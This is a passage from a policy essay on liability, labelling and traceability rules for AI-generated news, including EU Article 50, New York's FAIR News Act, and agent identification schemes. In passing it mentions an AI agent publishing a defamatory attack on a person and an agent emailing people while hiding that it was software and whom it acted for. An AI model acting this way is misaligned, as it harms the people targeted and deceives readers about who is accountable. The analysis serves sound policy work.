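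The gap in liability is easier to justify for public figures. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court deliberately left some false statements without a remedy, because people who fear being sued over every honest mistake may stop criticising the powerful. But the same rule protects an operator who publishes thousands of unread articles and, unlike a reporter who makes an honest mistake, never believed any particular one. A court could narrow the gap by treating the unsupervised publication of accusations about named people as reckless, at least once the operator has received complaints about earlier ones. That would stretch the present test, which depends on whether the publisher doubted a particular statement. The court would also have to avoid penalising newspapers that use automation carefully.

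Many victims will never get as far as these questions because they can't find the operator. A plaintiff in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order an internet company to reveal who ran an account. Anonymous speakers can object, and many courts require evidence of a valid claim before they will unmask anyone. In a 2025 dispute over accounts that had criticised immigration raids, a magistrate judge told Meta not to comply with subpoenas while the users' challenge was pending, according to MLRC's *Digital Review September 2025* (2025). Such protection helps critics of the government, but it could also keep Shambaugh from learning whom to sue, because he has difficulty identifying a false statement of fact.

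A victim who finds out who is responsible may find a company that has closed, as BNN did, or a person with no money. In July 2026 Delaware officials announced a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. If such a firm ran an agent that defamed somebody, the victim would have a named defendant, but the firm might be unable to pay damages unless the law required insurance or made its owners pay.

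## Disclosure rules and tracing who is responsible

Defamation law applies only after an article is published, and it helps only victims who can find someone to sue. Other rules, some in force and some only proposed, apply earlier. They cover three duties that people often confuse: telling readers that a model wrote a text, marking the text so that software can recognise it as model-written, and being able to name the person responsible.

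A publisher can disclose that AI wrote a text, show which model wrote it, or name the person responsible without doing the other two. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent, yet its operator is still anonymous. Claude's watermark shows which company's model wrote a text, but readers can't see it and it doesn't identify the user. A newspaper may print its editor's name in every issue without disclosing that a model writes the weather reports.

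### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. When a newspaper writes articles with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer.

Providers must mark generated text in a form that software can detect, unless their system only made standard edits or did not substantially change what the user supplied. New systems had to comply from 2 August, while systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

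Deployers who publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must tell readers that it was generated. In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, health, the courts and any economic or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. The duty covers a generated summary of a town council's decision, for example, and it applies even if hardly anyone reads the article, as long as a fairly large number of people could. Readers must be able to see the label when they start reading, so a watermark or a line in the terms of use is not enough.

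A publisher can leave out the label if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it. The Commission expects reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. The exemption lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, so an editor who has a chatbot condense an approved article needs to review it again.

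Under the guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details somewhere easy to find. Oddly, this means that a publisher has to name someone if it reviews its generated articles but not if it labels them, at least under Article 50.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply. Deployers who sign it commit to labelling AI content with the Commission's own icon or an equivalent, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

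The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €30 million, and a content farm with a turnover of €1 million risks up to €30,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the target of an unlabelled article, can complain to the authorities, though a fine would not compensate them.

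### Testing the exemption on Acutus

Acutus stopped publishing in April 2026, so its articles don't need labels, which are required only for texts published from 2 August. It is still a good test of the labelling rule because its reviewers typically worked through a model's list of problems in 44 seconds.

If Acutus had published the same articles that autumn, partly for readers in Europe, the articles would have needed labels unless the exemption applied, because subjects such as AI policy and drug prices are clearly of public interest. One of the Commission's examples of inadequate review closely resembles what Acutus seems to have done: an AI system reviews and edits generated articles, and a human editor makes only a superficial grammatical check. The 44 seconds alone wouldn't prove a breach. But the authorities would expect the operators to show that someone had read the drafts carefully,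 and the 42 articles published with the verdict "needs_revision" would make this difficult.

Acutus would probably fail the other condition no matter how carefully it reviewed its articles, because it named no editor or publisher. It could have avoided both problems by labelling everything as AI-generated. Readers of the attack on John Sherman would then have known that a model had written it, but they still would not have known who wanted it written.

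A client who orders such an article may have no duty to label it either. The Commission does not count a company as a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide how to use AI. The same reasoning would presumably cover someone who orders articles from a vendor.

Many personal attacks would also fall outside the rule. Article 50 does not require individuals to label what they produce in a purely personal, non-professional activity, and the Commission's examples include people who post deepfakes on social media. If a man has a model write an attack on his former wife and posts it on his blog, he probably doesn't have to label it. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who called the project a "social experiment", might qualify for the same exclusion unless the project brought in regular income.

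### New York's bill on AI-written news

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The act would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content accessible in the state that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026).

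The Post-Journal thought Governor Hochul was likely to sign the FAIR News Act, but her veto of another AI bill, announced on 20 November, makes that less certain. The vetoed bill, which had passed almost unanimously, would have required AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI falsely claimed that several state lawmakers, including them, had faced allegations of sexual harassment (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul objected that the bill treated all generative AI alike and might be unconstitutional. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it regulates the press, which US courts protect strongly.

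The act exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. In the United States, a work generated entirely by AI is not eligible, but one with enough human authorship is, even if it includes generated passages. New York would therefore ask whether a person contributed to the writing, while the EU asks whether a person checked it:

| How the article was made | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
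| A model writes it and nobody reads it | Label | Label |
| A model writes it, and an editor checks every fact and changes nothing | No label, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Label |
| A writer reworks a generated draft extensively and checks no facts | Label | Probably no label |

The EU's test is better at identifying articles likely to contain false statements. For example, the builder's invented confession could remain in the article through any number of rewrites if nobody asked him about it.

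In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association expects the act to have little practical effect, because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright. The association still opposes the act, pointing out that a station could be liable for an accurate story, or for a story from an outside supplier that the station didn't know was AI-generated.

Much of the opposition to the act is on constitutional grounds. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, argues that the act would force publishers to carry a government-chosen message, and expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The act also leaves "substantially" undefined, so editors would have to guess when they need a label, and the attorney general would have wide discretion to decide whether they had complied.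 According to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), penalties would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop publication. Press groups worry most about the power to seek a court order, because a hostile official could use it against critical coverage.

New York requires labels on advertisements that use AI-generated performers, according to the Associated Press's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). This requirement is a weak precedent for news because advertising has less constitutional protection than journalism.

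The act's Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, said that soon after she introduced it in July 2025, a website reported that it had already passed. The site listed no directors, and she thought the story was clearly written by AI. Her bill would require such a site to label its stories, but the attorney general would first have to find out who ran it, which is much harder than finding an established newspaper.

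### Rules that newsrooms set for themselves

Reuters, the Guardian and the Canadian broadcaster CBC had all published guidelines on generative AI by the summer of 2023. The Associated Press told its staff that year to treat anything a model produced as unvetted source material. The German Press Council, a self-regulatory body that hears complaints about newspapers and magazines, holds editors responsible for everything they publish, including generated text. Editors therefore can't blame the software for an error, but readers may still not know that a model was involved.

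Such policies often fail. Ars Technica already banned unlabelled generated material when it published the false Shambaugh quotations, and the Sacramento Bee's required review did not catch the error in the Swalwell story. The newspaper study found that many papers have no public policy.

Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, supports New York's bill partly because newsrooms can change their own guidelines at any time and nobody can enforce them. Union contracts are one alternative, and the Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports that negotiating them has produced the strongest restrictions on AI in newsrooms so far. Contracts let journalists enforce the rules without giving the state power over what a paper prints, but they don't cover sites like Acutus, which had no journalists to unionise.

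### What labels do to readers' trust

Supporters of disclosure hope it will restore trust in the news. Experiments suggest that a label mostly lowers trust in the labelled article.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two online experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. They put AI labels on some headlines and varied whether the headlines were true and whether a person or a model had written them. The labels lowered participants' accuracy ratings and their willingness to share the headlines, regardless of whether the headlines were true or who had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

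A label like this doesn't help readers separate true stories from false ones, because it lowers their belief in both. Participants in the experiment assumed that a labelled headline was written entirely by AI, without human supervision. They were often wrong, but the assumption would be roughly right for articles labelled under Article 50, since a publisher that reviews its articles properly doesn't need to label them. A publisher that wants to avoid the loss of trust has a reason to pay for proper review, or to claim falsely that it did. The label would no longer indicate a lack of review if nervous editors put it on everything, which R Street Institute considers a rational response to New York's bill.

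Toff and Simon (2024), in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, tested how American readers responded to articles that a model had actually written. Readers trusted the news organisation less when it disclosed this, even though they rated the articles as no less accurate or fair. The loss of trust largely disappeared when the article also listed its sources. Readers can check a list of sources, which may be more useful to them than knowing that a model wrote the article.

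Labels can also change how readers see unlabelled articles. Suppose 90 of 1,000 articles are AI-generated, about the rate in the newspaper study, and publishers label 60 of them. A reader who assumes that every unlabelled article is human-written will be wrong about 30 of the remaining 940, or 3%, compared with 9% without labels. But the 30 come from publishers who broke the rule, and readers may trust those articles more than they did before because the label is missing.

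### Tying an agent to its operator

After the attack on him, Shambaugh called for rules to identify AI agents, trace their owners and hold operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. He argued on The Shamblog that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to blame, and that an agent can be edited or copied endlessly. A bad reputation attached to the name MJ Rathbun would do little harm to the agent's operator, who could run the same software under another name the next day.

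Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If "Michael Chen" was an agent and had followed this rule, Nathan Calvin would have learned from the first email that software was writing to him and who had sent it. Tyler Johnston might then not have needed to infer the sender from client lists. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act itself requires only that people be aware they are dealing with an AI system. Even under the guidelines, an agent run by a contractor might name only the contractor.

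*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. To get an identifier for an agent, its operator could prove their identity to a registration service, which would issue the agent with a signed digital credential. A platform such as GitHub would check the credential before allowing an automated account to post. Readers would see that the account was an agent but not who operated it, though a court could order the service to reveal the operator's name to someone with a valid claim. The Commission mentions the EU's digital identity wallets as one place to keep such credentials.

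With this system, Shambaugh could have asked a court in February for the operator's name. The court might have refused, because his defamation claim was weak. A log of the operator's messages would have been at least as useful to him, because it could have shown whether anyone ordered the attack.

Platforms currently have few duties of this kind. The AI Act does not treat a site that only hosts other people's generated text as a deployer, and the Commission merely encourages hosts to preserve labels. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings among the steps that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but that passage covers images, audio and video, not text.

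### Objections to labels and identification

Anonymity protects people with good reasons to hide, such as a nurse describing conditions on her ward or the critics of immigration raids whose accounts the US government tried to unmask. Requiring only agents to register would still affect these people, because a platform can't be sure which accounts are agents unless it checks everyone, and a database of everyone's identity would attract both hackers and governments. A milder rule would rely on agents to declare themselves and check only accounts that behave like software, as MJ Rathbun did by working for 59 hours without a break, but it would miss agents that are active only during the hours a person would be.

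Shambaugh acknowledged that the major AI companies' safety measures won't help with models that people run on their own computers. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but it exempts providers of separate components, such as a model that isn't a complete system, and users can remove a mark from software they control. Platforms can avoid part of this problem by asking for a credential with each account, whatever model the agent uses. This doesn't work for operations that publish on their own websites, as the Russian network CopyCop does. Hosting companies and sellers of web addresses could also ask for identification, but a determined operator would look for a company in a country that doesn't require it.

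Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt in August 2026 that the EU's marking rule will mostly burden people who use AI properly. He uses AI to help review and edit his own articles, and fears that a watermark will show only that AI was used, not how, and that hostile readers can turn this into an accusation. He points out that the EU's code doesn't require marks on text that a model has only tidied or translated, but Anthropic marks that text too. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide, because it says it has no durable way to limit it to users in the EU.

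His warning about accusations is reasonable, given what happened to Sally McGraw with ordinary detectors. It is somewhat premature for Claude's watermark, because the public can't test for it. But news organisations can get approval to run the test, and an editor might well treat a match as proof that a freelancer cheated.

Agent registration would have the same imbalance. A hobbyist whose agent posts bird sightings would have to hand over identification, while someone planning an attack could use false papers or publish where none is required. Registration would probably work best on careless operators, who plan no attack and so have little reason to avoid it.
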